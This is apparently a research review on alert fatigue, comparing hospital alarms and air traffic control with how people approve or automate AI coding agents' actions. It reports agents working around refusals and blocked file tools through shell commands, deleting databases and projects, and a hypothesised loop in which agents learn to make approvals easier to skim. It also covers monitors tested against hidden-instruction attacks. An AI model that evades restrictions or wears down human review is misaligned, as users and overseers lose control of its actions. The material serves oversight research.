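Air traffic control provides the clearest evidence that false alerts don't always make people ignore later ones. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks to determine whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and whether two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or late responses, and no more close approaches.

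False and unnecessary alerts are common in air traffic control. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the American centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a real alert that a tired controller ignored could count as a nuisance. This makes the figures less useful for studying fatigue. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the aircraft's paths.

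Several differences from a hospital ward could explain why the controllers kept responding. The most important is probably that their main task is watching aircraft on a screen, so they did not depend on the alert for information. A nurse outside a patient's room may know only that something has set off the monitor. In Bonafide and colleagues' smaller study, the text message sent to nurses gave the room number and the word "monitor", but no details of the patient's condition.

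The controllers' alerts were also true much more often. With 53% of alerts true, checking every one is worthwhile if the harm from missing a true alert is at least about twice the burden of a check. In the larger Philadelphia study, where 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, the harm would have to be about 235 times the burden. Checking takes a controller little effort because the aircraft are already on the screen, whereas a nurse has to interrupt other work and walk to the room. Even someone with no fatigue would therefore have good reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

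The study compared only a handful of facilities, which may have differed in traffic, staff experience and equipment, so it does not prove that controllers are unaffected by false alarms. Controllers also often acted before an alert, so they may have done well because they did not depend on the alerts, rather than because they still trusted them.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts classified 313 as false. Controllers were unlikely to be overloaded by about one alert a day, but it would be understandable if they distrusted the alerts. The other two alerts are too few to show whether controllers had become less likely to respond to a real one.

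### More alerts and less time

Busy periods bring more alerts and leave less time to answer them, so alerts can look harmful in observational data even when they are not. Suppose nurses take 5 minutes to answer an alarm on a quiet afternoon and 12 minutes on a busy one, regardless of the number of alarms. If quiet afternoons bring 20 alarms every two hours and busy ones bring 60, recorded response times will more than double as alarms triple. Halving the alarms would not make responses faster, because the nurses would be just as busy.

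The error can also go the other way. Sicker patients set off more alarms, and nurses may respond to them faster out of concern. In the larger Philadelphia study, children with complex conditions waited a median of 5.3 minutes for a response, and the others waited 11.1. If needless alarms slowed nurses down by about as much as concern sped them up, the alarms would seem harmless.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but they rarely measure the most important one, what the person was doing when the alert arrived. Bonafide and colleagues' cameras covered the patient's room, so when an alarm sounded while the nurse was elsewhere, the recording could not show whether the nurse was resuscitating another child or had decided to ignore the alarm. Ancker and colleagues' records also lacked information about interruptions or time pressure during a visit. Comparing each clinician's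 busy and quiet days would remove differences in personality and training, but it would not separate the effect of extra alerts from the effect of the extra work that came with them.

A better comparison would vary the number of alerts independently of workload, for example by changing alarm settings on randomly chosen wards. It would also need enough important alarms. Suppose heavy exposure to needless alarms raises the share of important alarms that nurses answer too late from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 870 important alarms, split evenly between heavy and lighter exposure. The larger Philadelphia study recorded 50 important alarms in 551 hours of video, so at that rate the new study would need about 9,600 hours.

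## How people supervise deployed AI agents: usage records, interviews and failure reports

AI agents have a much shorter record of real-world use than hospital alarms, and most of that record belongs to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic can count how often Claude Code users approve permission prompts, turn them off or interrupt the agent. Like a hospital's override rate, these counts show what people did but seldom whether it was the right decision. Surveys, interviews and public complaints partly explain why people made those decisions.

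### Approvals and rejections

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If Anthropic measured both the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Growing fatigue could explain the drop, but so could newer models that propose fewer objectionable commands. The two figures probably also cover different people, because the product was gaining users quickly.

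In the August account, users rejected 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The rejections at least show that users don't approve everything they are shown.

However, the contrast could arise even if reviewers paid equal attention to plans and commands, because plans are drafts and many drafts need changes. Suppose 43% of plans and 3.3% of commands have a problem. A reviewer who notices 90% of the problems in each, and rejects nothing else, would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. People also commonly reject a plan to ask for a better one, and those who use the planning feature may already be more careful.

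Users may also be better at judging plans than commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. Of these, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who knows what they want can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan, whereas judging a command requires predicting its effects. Anthropic could test whether users' attention also differs between plans and commands by planting flawed plans, as it did with dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 testers.

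### Rules that users write for themselves

Many users have set their agents to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

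Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or upload data. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a broad one. If they are percentages of the users who had written rules, about a quarter of all active users had a broad rule.

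A broad approval rule works like a crude baseline. A user who approves fifty harmless Python programs and then writes a rule allowing all Python programs is predicting future behaviour from past behaviour, as a learned baseline does. But the rule keeps no counts, so it allows the four-hundredth deletion by a Python program just as it allows the first, and it treats new behaviour no differently from familiar behaviour. It stays in force until the user remembers to delete it, even if the user moves from a hobby project to a company's live system or a new model that behaves differently replaces the old one. A baseline that updates too slowly would still eventually adjust to these changes.

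Some permission prompts make it easy to grant an agent far more than it requested. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requested permission to replace one word in one file. One option was to approve the edit and never be asked about the editing command again. That command can also change other files, so a user who chose this option to allow one small edit could permanently allow many others.

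The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to check each action on a live system by hand might not realise that an old rule now lets every Python program run unchecked.

A broad permission rule can be reasonable when the agent's environment limits the damage it can do. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Bypassing every check in a disposable copy of a project, with no network access, risks little beyond the copy. The 25% of sessions that began with checks bypassed may include many like this, but Anthropic does not count them separately.

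### Why practitioners say they approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers. Respondents could give more than one.

| What practitioners said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
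| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |
| They read requests carefully | 48% |
| They skim requests | 34% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They approve by default | 21% |

Habit was a common theme in the interviews. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". This sounds like habituation, although someone whose trust had grown for good reason might say the same. About a third of survey respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

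Deadlines also affected how people supervised agents. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a fast tool.

Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to make any justified deletions personally. Approving an edit unread can be reasonable if someone checks it later, and 52% of respondents said they review the result once the agent has finished. Later review works for a changed file but not for a leaked password or a message to a client, and an approval rate does not distinguish between these cases.

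People probably overstate how attentive they are. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. Only 14% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, though the two groups worked under very different conditions. People also cannot report a risk they never noticed, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be more interested in the subject than most users.

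Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers about specific actions, which makes it harder to give a flattering general answer. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share varied by action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to say they often approved some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%).

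Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions freely may run into more problems, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would change people's habits.

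### Less care, or a different kind of supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

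The rise in automatic approval could mean that people become less careful as agents become familiar, or that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which gives it some support, since people who had stopped watching would not be expected to do so.

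However, most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting an agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the listed reasons specifically concerned a dangerous action. A user who is good at keeping an agent on task can still miss a command that uploads a password.

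The change of mode may also explain part of the increase. When the agent asks before each step, a user can object by refusing, so there is less need to interrupt. If experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, and not how they behaved in either mode, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%. That gap seems too large for the change of mode to explain the whole increase. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the interruption rate for each mode.

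The most experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted agents more or worked on more demanding projects than someone with ten sessions. Their turns may also have been longer. If their turns lasted twice as long as beginners' turns on average, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than beginners make by interrupting 5% of theirs.

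Wu, Wermke and colleagues partly tested whether people who delegate more also take more care in other ways. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often those developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. More autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of the 77 comparisons. It was not associated with greater use of safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, in any of 110 comparisons.

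This counts against the more comforting version of Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't rule out closer watching. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The researchers did not test whether these developers review prompts less closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, while 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some must do both, perhaps on different tasks.

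In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' data, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities for only 2%. A single baseline setting for everyone would therefore suit many people badly. But a system that learned each user's tolerance would ask the fewest questions of people who grant the most autonomy, and those people also tend to review the least.

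People may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without a record of mistakes that people should have caught, a change in the intervention rate doesn't show whether supervision has improved.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where there are more steps to approve. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the office assistant would take about 16 irreversible actions in 2,000, not far above the ten prompts its user can read carefully. The assistant's real number would probably be higher, because Anthropic counts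 an email to a customer as irreversible and almost half of the actions it studied were in software engineering. A model classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests.

### Harm in manually approved and automatically reviewed sessions

In its most direct field comparison, Anthropic measured harm in manually approved and auto mode Claude Code sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

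The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, all flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally harmful. The systems could just as easily have flagged more harmless sessions in manual mode, which would hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions to rule out these distortions.

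Users also chose the mode themselves, often according to the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers whom Anthropic selected to talk about the product. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does so when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many users switch to manual review for riskier work, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious harm and would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. But people also use auto mode for long unattended tasks, which give the agent more time to do damage in a single session.

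Users' broad rules remain active in manual mode, so some commands may have run without a prompt, and those commands may have caused some of the harm. The 6.3% measures manual mode as people actually use it, so it cannot show how well careful reading works. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

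The grading may also undercount auto mode's failures. A grading model might mistake a vague request for consent, the same error that usually causes auto mode's reviewer to miss harm. It would then classify some failures as actions the user had requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Human graders who did not know which mode each session had used would provide a better check.

At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but mistaken blocks alone could account for it. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. To show that the blocks were useful, someone would have to check how many of them stopped harmful actions.

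Like the tester study, the flagged sessions suggest that auto mode probably catches more than the average user does. They are weak evidence of how much more, because each of these biases could be large.

### Public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an analysis from April 2026, draws on 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and exclude duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most (205) come from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed incidents, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

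Problems with user review contributed to the failures in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, with six reports involving both. Most of the 105 therefore involved people switching prompts off rather than reading them badly. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its protection against deletions to clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

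The reports also suggest practitioners may rely too much on being able to undo mistakes. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, such as the loss of work the user had not yet saved to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, and version control usually doesn't protect anything outside it.

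These percentages describe what people chose to report. People are unlikely to write about a file they restored in ten seconds, so permanent losses are probably over-represented. They also cannot report a stolen password they never noticed, and security researchers had to uncover such cases. The collection also omits cases where an approval prompt worked, because nobody files a report about a deletion they refused.

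For the same reason, the reports cannot show how much automatic approval increases the risk. It played a part in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These two figures are not comparable, because they cover different products and dates, and many of the reports describe flaws that had not harmed anyone. If they were comparable, they would suggest that sessions without checks are hardly more dangerous than others, since sessions twice as dangerous would account for about 40% of reports. The reports also cannot show whether Claude Code, with 97 reports, is safer than Cursor, with 37, because that would require knowing how much people used each one.

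The collection is most useful for showing how things go wrong. In 77 reports, an agent could use a shell command to read, change or delete a file even though a user or a policy had blocked its file tools from doing so.

### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Amazon gives both fatigue and agents' tendency to find another route as reasons to rely less on human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told Lyons (2026) in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared this to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take small shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become standard practice.

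Brandwine's main example was hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. The field evidence from hospitals is more mixed, and he offered no measurements of Amazon's reviewers. His description fits the decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers, but most of those testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when by his account they should still have been doing a good job.

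The other reason is that an agent that receives a bare refusal tends to look for another way to reach the same goal. According to the French technology site Clubic, Brandwine described an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database and treated deleting it as a valid step. Amazon got better results by telling the agent why the action was forbidden, and Brandwine recommends putting the constraint in the original instructions. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

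This problem would remain even if people read every prompt with perfect attention, because an agent refused one command can pursue the same goal with another. Amazon therefore uses two levels of rules. Fixed limits forbid some actions, such as deleting entire servers. Within those limits, the system generates a policy for each task that restricts the agent's actions based on what the user wants to do. Amazon sells a product with rules of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

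The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but their statements are milder. A Google Cloud executive described agents that do routine security work under human oversight. According to Clubic, IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage without approving every action. Clubic also points out a legal difficulty, since Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, however quickly they act.

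Amazon still uses some human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after failures that lost it orders. This is consistent with Brandwine's objection, which is to asking people to make many small decisions quickly. A senior engineer reviewing a finished change has a substantial question to answer and can take time over it, like a Claude Code user reviewing a plan.

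### What agents now do by default

Other companies have moved away from asking about every action. The table shows how six coding agents handled files by default when *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared them. The row for Claude Code describes its manual mode. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a command can reach.

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
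|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The columns on changing and using files apply only to the agents' built-in file tools. Shell commands follow separate rules, so agents could often use them to get around a restriction.

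OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex also starts with network access off. Its optional Auto-review feature resembles Claude Code's auto mode but applies only to actions that would go beyond the sandbox. A separate agent decides whether to approve these actions in place of the user. Requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

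On a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that only about 8% of actions needed a decision. The sandbox therefore removed the need for far more prompts than the reviewer did. OpenAI presents the 99.1% as a measure of usability and tests safety separately on artificial cases, since a high approval rate is not good evidence of careful review, whether the reviewer is a model or a person.

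Anthropic has extended automatic review beyond programming. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise customers and people using the API or cloud platforms still had to opt in. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode from the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing the default for their organisations. The safety figures Anthropic published with the change come only from Claude Code, whose users can often restore a damaged file from version control. They do not measure how often automatic review would stop an office assistant from sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

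## Trials of ways to reduce prompts and keep attention

Auto mode and similar reviewers reduce prompts by deciding for the user. Other remedies fix the alerts, limit what a system can damage, or change the questions that reach a person. Trials of these remedies usually measure the number of alerts, which does not show how much harm people miss afterwards.

### Repairing faulty alerts

A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the burden. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined six months of hospital alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American health system. About 1,500 different alerts could interrupt a clinician's work, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty specialists discussed why clinicians dismissed the worst alerts. The table shows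 five of these alerts.

| Alert | Times shown | Share dismissed | Times someone acted on it | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 303,166 | 99% | 3,643 | Appears if a doctor starts the check before the pharmacist has finished |
| Clinician not on the emergency treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | 4,494 | Appears when an outpatient clinician opens the patient's record |
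| Possible suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | 2,711 | Responds to old diagnoses instead of the reason for admission |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 117,186 | 96% | 4,211 | Asks for documents that staff cannot complete during the visit |
| Allergies not verified | 101,397 | 98% | 2,231 | Appears if a doctor gets there before the nurse or pharmacist |

Some of these faults have obvious fixes. For example, the medication alert could wait until the pharmacist has finished, which would spare doctors the interruption without hiding anything they need to know. Other faults are harder to remove. Eight of the 11 alerts had consistently high override counts, and the panel attributed four of those eight to regulatory requirements.

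The other three alerts had risen sharply during the six months. One warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, around the time the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error or recent change in the alert's logic. A fixed rule, like a frozen baseline, can therefore become faulty when the work around it changes.

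Override counts are good for finding candidates for repair, but a hospital can't tell from them which alerts it can safely retire. Clinicians dismissed the eight steady alerts about 1.05 million times and acted on them about 55,000 times. Retiring all eight would also lose those responses, and someone would have to check how many had helped a patient. Al Wahsh and colleagues set out to develop a way of finding and correcting faulty alerts, so their figures are better evidence of the sources of the burden than of how removing it affects patients.

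### Tailoring limits to the patient

A simpler way to reduce bedside alarms is to adjust the limits that trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from intensive care units. In one, by Clemenson and Tellson, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% reduced needless alarms by up to 43%.

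Even a 43% cut would leave most alarms needless. In Bonafide and colleagues' recordings, 13% of intensive-care alarms and 1% of ward alarms needed action. If a hospital with those figures removed 43% of the needless alarms and kept every useful one, the share needing action would rise to 21% in intensive care but stay under 2% on the ward, where nurses would have little more reason than before to hurry to an alarm.

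The assumption that no useful alarms are lost also needs testing. If an upper limit of 120 heartbeats a minute is widened by 15%, to 138, a patient who is bleeding internally and has a heart rate of 130 would no longer set off that alarm. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured what happened to patients, and they warn against treating a change in the number of alarms as a change in safety. In one of the nine studies, alarms increased after staff tailored the limits. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that alarm-management programmes had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

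A larger body of research has examined patient outcomes, but it tests the monitors themselves, not particular alarm settings. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* (Areia, Biggs and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven studies with 4,127 patients that compared wearable monitors with the usual periodic checks by staff.

| Outcome | Change with wearable monitors | 95% confidence interval |
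|---|---|---|
| Transfers to intensive care | 13% lower | 34% lower to 15% higher |
| Emergency team calls | 16% lower | 31% lower to 1% higher |
| Major complications | 45% lower | 76% lower to 30% higher |
| Deaths | 52% lower | 82% lower to 29% higher |

Every estimate favours the monitors, but none is precise enough to rule out the possibility that they have no effect. Shaw and colleagues' later review was more positive, with most studies that examined detection of deterioration reporting that it happened earlier. Earlier detection may not change patient outcomes, particularly if staff are slow to act. Areia and colleagues recommend adjusting alarms to reduce false ones and prompt faster action, but they base this on reading the studies side by side, because the pooled figures do not compare different alarm limits.

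A trial comparing two sets of alarm limits would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2% to 1.5%. Counting late responses to important alarms instead would take fewer patients, but someone would have to decide which alarms were important.

### Learning which alerts people dismiss

To fix an alert, someone has to work out what is wrong with it. Software could instead learn from past responses which alerts a person will dismiss, and hide them. Training data are plentiful because every dismissal is an example, and the software could use details such as the drug, the patient's history and the clinician's earlier choices.

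The Mayo Clinic's alert about suicidal thoughts shows the main danger of hiding alerts that nurses are predicted to ignore. Software that always hid this alert would predict nurses' responses correctly 98% of the time, but it would also hide the alerts that nurses acted on, about 15 a day. The panel explained that the alert appears for people who came to hospital for something else because it looks at diagnoses, such as depression, on a patient's long-term problem list. Changing that trigger would be a better fix because it would remove needless alerts for a reason that clinicians can check, rather than because nurses usually ignore them.

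A trial of learned suppression should report the share of useful alerts that the software hides, as well as the total reduction. For example, suppose the software hides 500 of 1,000 alerts, including five of the 20 useful ones. It has halved the number of alerts, and 99% of those it hid were needless, but it has also hidden a quarter of the useful ones.

Software that learns from tired people makes this worse. Suppose 8% of alerts of one kind deserve action, and the software hides any kind that people dismiss more than 95% of the time. Careful clinicians dismiss 92% of these alerts, so the software keeps showing them. Tired clinicians who overlook half of the important ones dismiss 96%, so the software hides these alerts from everyone. Nobody can then respond to them, so the records contain nothing that would correct the mistake.

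Labels from people who were not under pressure at the time would avoid this problem. Experts could read the notes for a sample of dismissed alerts, as Miller and colleagues' experts did for drug interactions, and the software could learn from their judgments. Labeling each example this way would take far more work than counting clicks, but the software would learn which alerts matter instead of which ones people skip.

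An AI agent could also learn to change the prompts themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes a possible feedback loop in agents trained on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so training favours more of them, even if nobody intends it, and users then have even less to examine. The loop is a hypothesis, but developers could look for it by checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

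### Limiting the damage

A sandbox eliminates many permission prompts because users need to approve only actions that go outside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% in internal use.

At that rate, an office worker who would have seen 100 prompts sees 16. If one of the 100 concerned a harmful action outside the sandbox, it is now one of 16, so each remaining prompt deserves more attention. A sandbox also works just as well when the user is tired, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of the action.

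The 84% figure, however, measures prompts, not how much harm still occurs. The agent can still act freely inside the sandbox. In public reports of agents damaging files, the harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. A sandbox around the folder might have contained the harm in those cases, but it would not have protected the files inside. The system also needs a backup so that users can restore those files. A sandbox is even less useful for an assistant whose job is to send messages, because the messages have to leave the sandbox.

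The protection also depends on where people draw the boundary. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during development work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the accident to a boundary that was too wide, because the agent's settings allowed it to write to live data. Wang and colleagues also point out that boundaries tend to widen over time. Each click on "always allow" adds a permission, and no deployed system they examined had a principled way to revoke permissions when a task ended. An expiry date on each permission would be a simple remedy, though users would have to answer some questions again.

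### Asking about plans, batches and consequences

When an action needs a person's decision, designers can ask that person to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject far more plans than single commands, perhaps because they read plans more closely or just because plans are drafts. A plan only describes what the agent intends to do, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Because approval of a plan doesn't cover departures from it, a system that relies on plan approval has to compare each later action with the plan and ask again when they differ.

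An agent can also ask a clarifying question before it starts work. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask about unclear instructions improved task success by up to 74%. The figure measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, but the two probably overlap. The office worker could easily answer "Do you mean only the old drafts?", and the answer could keep the agent from deleting colleagues' files.

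In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. The user gets one larger task instead of many small interruptions, and can judge related changes more easily side by side. Because the changes have already been made, the method suits edits that the user can reverse. A long batch can also hide one bad item among hundreds of good ones, and a better display does not necessarily solve this. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, an interface helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but also increased their false confidence.

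Designers can also state an action's consequence, as in the most effective of the four prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. That prompt quotes the user's original restriction but leaves the user to judge whether the action violates it. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement.

The consequence statement was less helpful when harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or a plain log of the same facts. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. A step-by-step explanation might work better for this type of harm, though the numbers are small.

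To produce these statements, a monitor has to track where every file came from. It records the tools the agent actually uses and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. When the agent writes a new file after reading others, the monitor treats the new file as derived from all of them. It then compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

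Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without people, using it to block both violations and unknowns. They ran two small language models on tasks containing hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent, and on matching harmless tasks.

| Agent | Monitor | Attacked tasks in which the agent did harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
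| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

This test measured both missed harms and false alarms, and the tradeoff was favourable. The monitor prevented about 50 harmful outcomes for each agent and stopped four harmless tasks. In a separate check, it raised an alert or returned "unknown" for 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless actions. If the office assistant took 100 consequential actions in a day, one of them harmful, the monitor would flag about seven at those rates, within the worker's alert budget of ten prompts.

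These results depend on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some records, blocking every unknown reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%. They suggest sending the unknowns to a person instead, with a note of what is missing. Their test used only 24 pairs of scripted scenarios. An ordinary office, with many applications and vaguer instructions, would probably produce more unknowns.

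### Adding effort to the prompts that matter

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that a person who supervises an agent sometimes needs a step to be harder, although software designers usually try to make each step easier. People answer routine questions quickly and automatically. They do not easily switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task, and an interface that accepts a quick click gives them no reason to.

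Their paper collects several ways to make people think before they approve an action. A prompt for a high-stakes action could ask what assumption the approval rests on, or what evidence would change the user's mind. It could also ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal. For example, the office worker might have to estimate how many files the tidy-up should delete. If the worker enters ten and the agent's plan lists 400, the system can point out the difference even if the worker would have skimmed the list.

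Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi did not test these ideas on agents' users, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on automation. The added effort could also become less effective over time. In Busse and colleagues' replication, even people who had to swipe across each message noticed a change less often after many repetitions. Similarly, someone who has to justify every approval may soon type the same few words each time.

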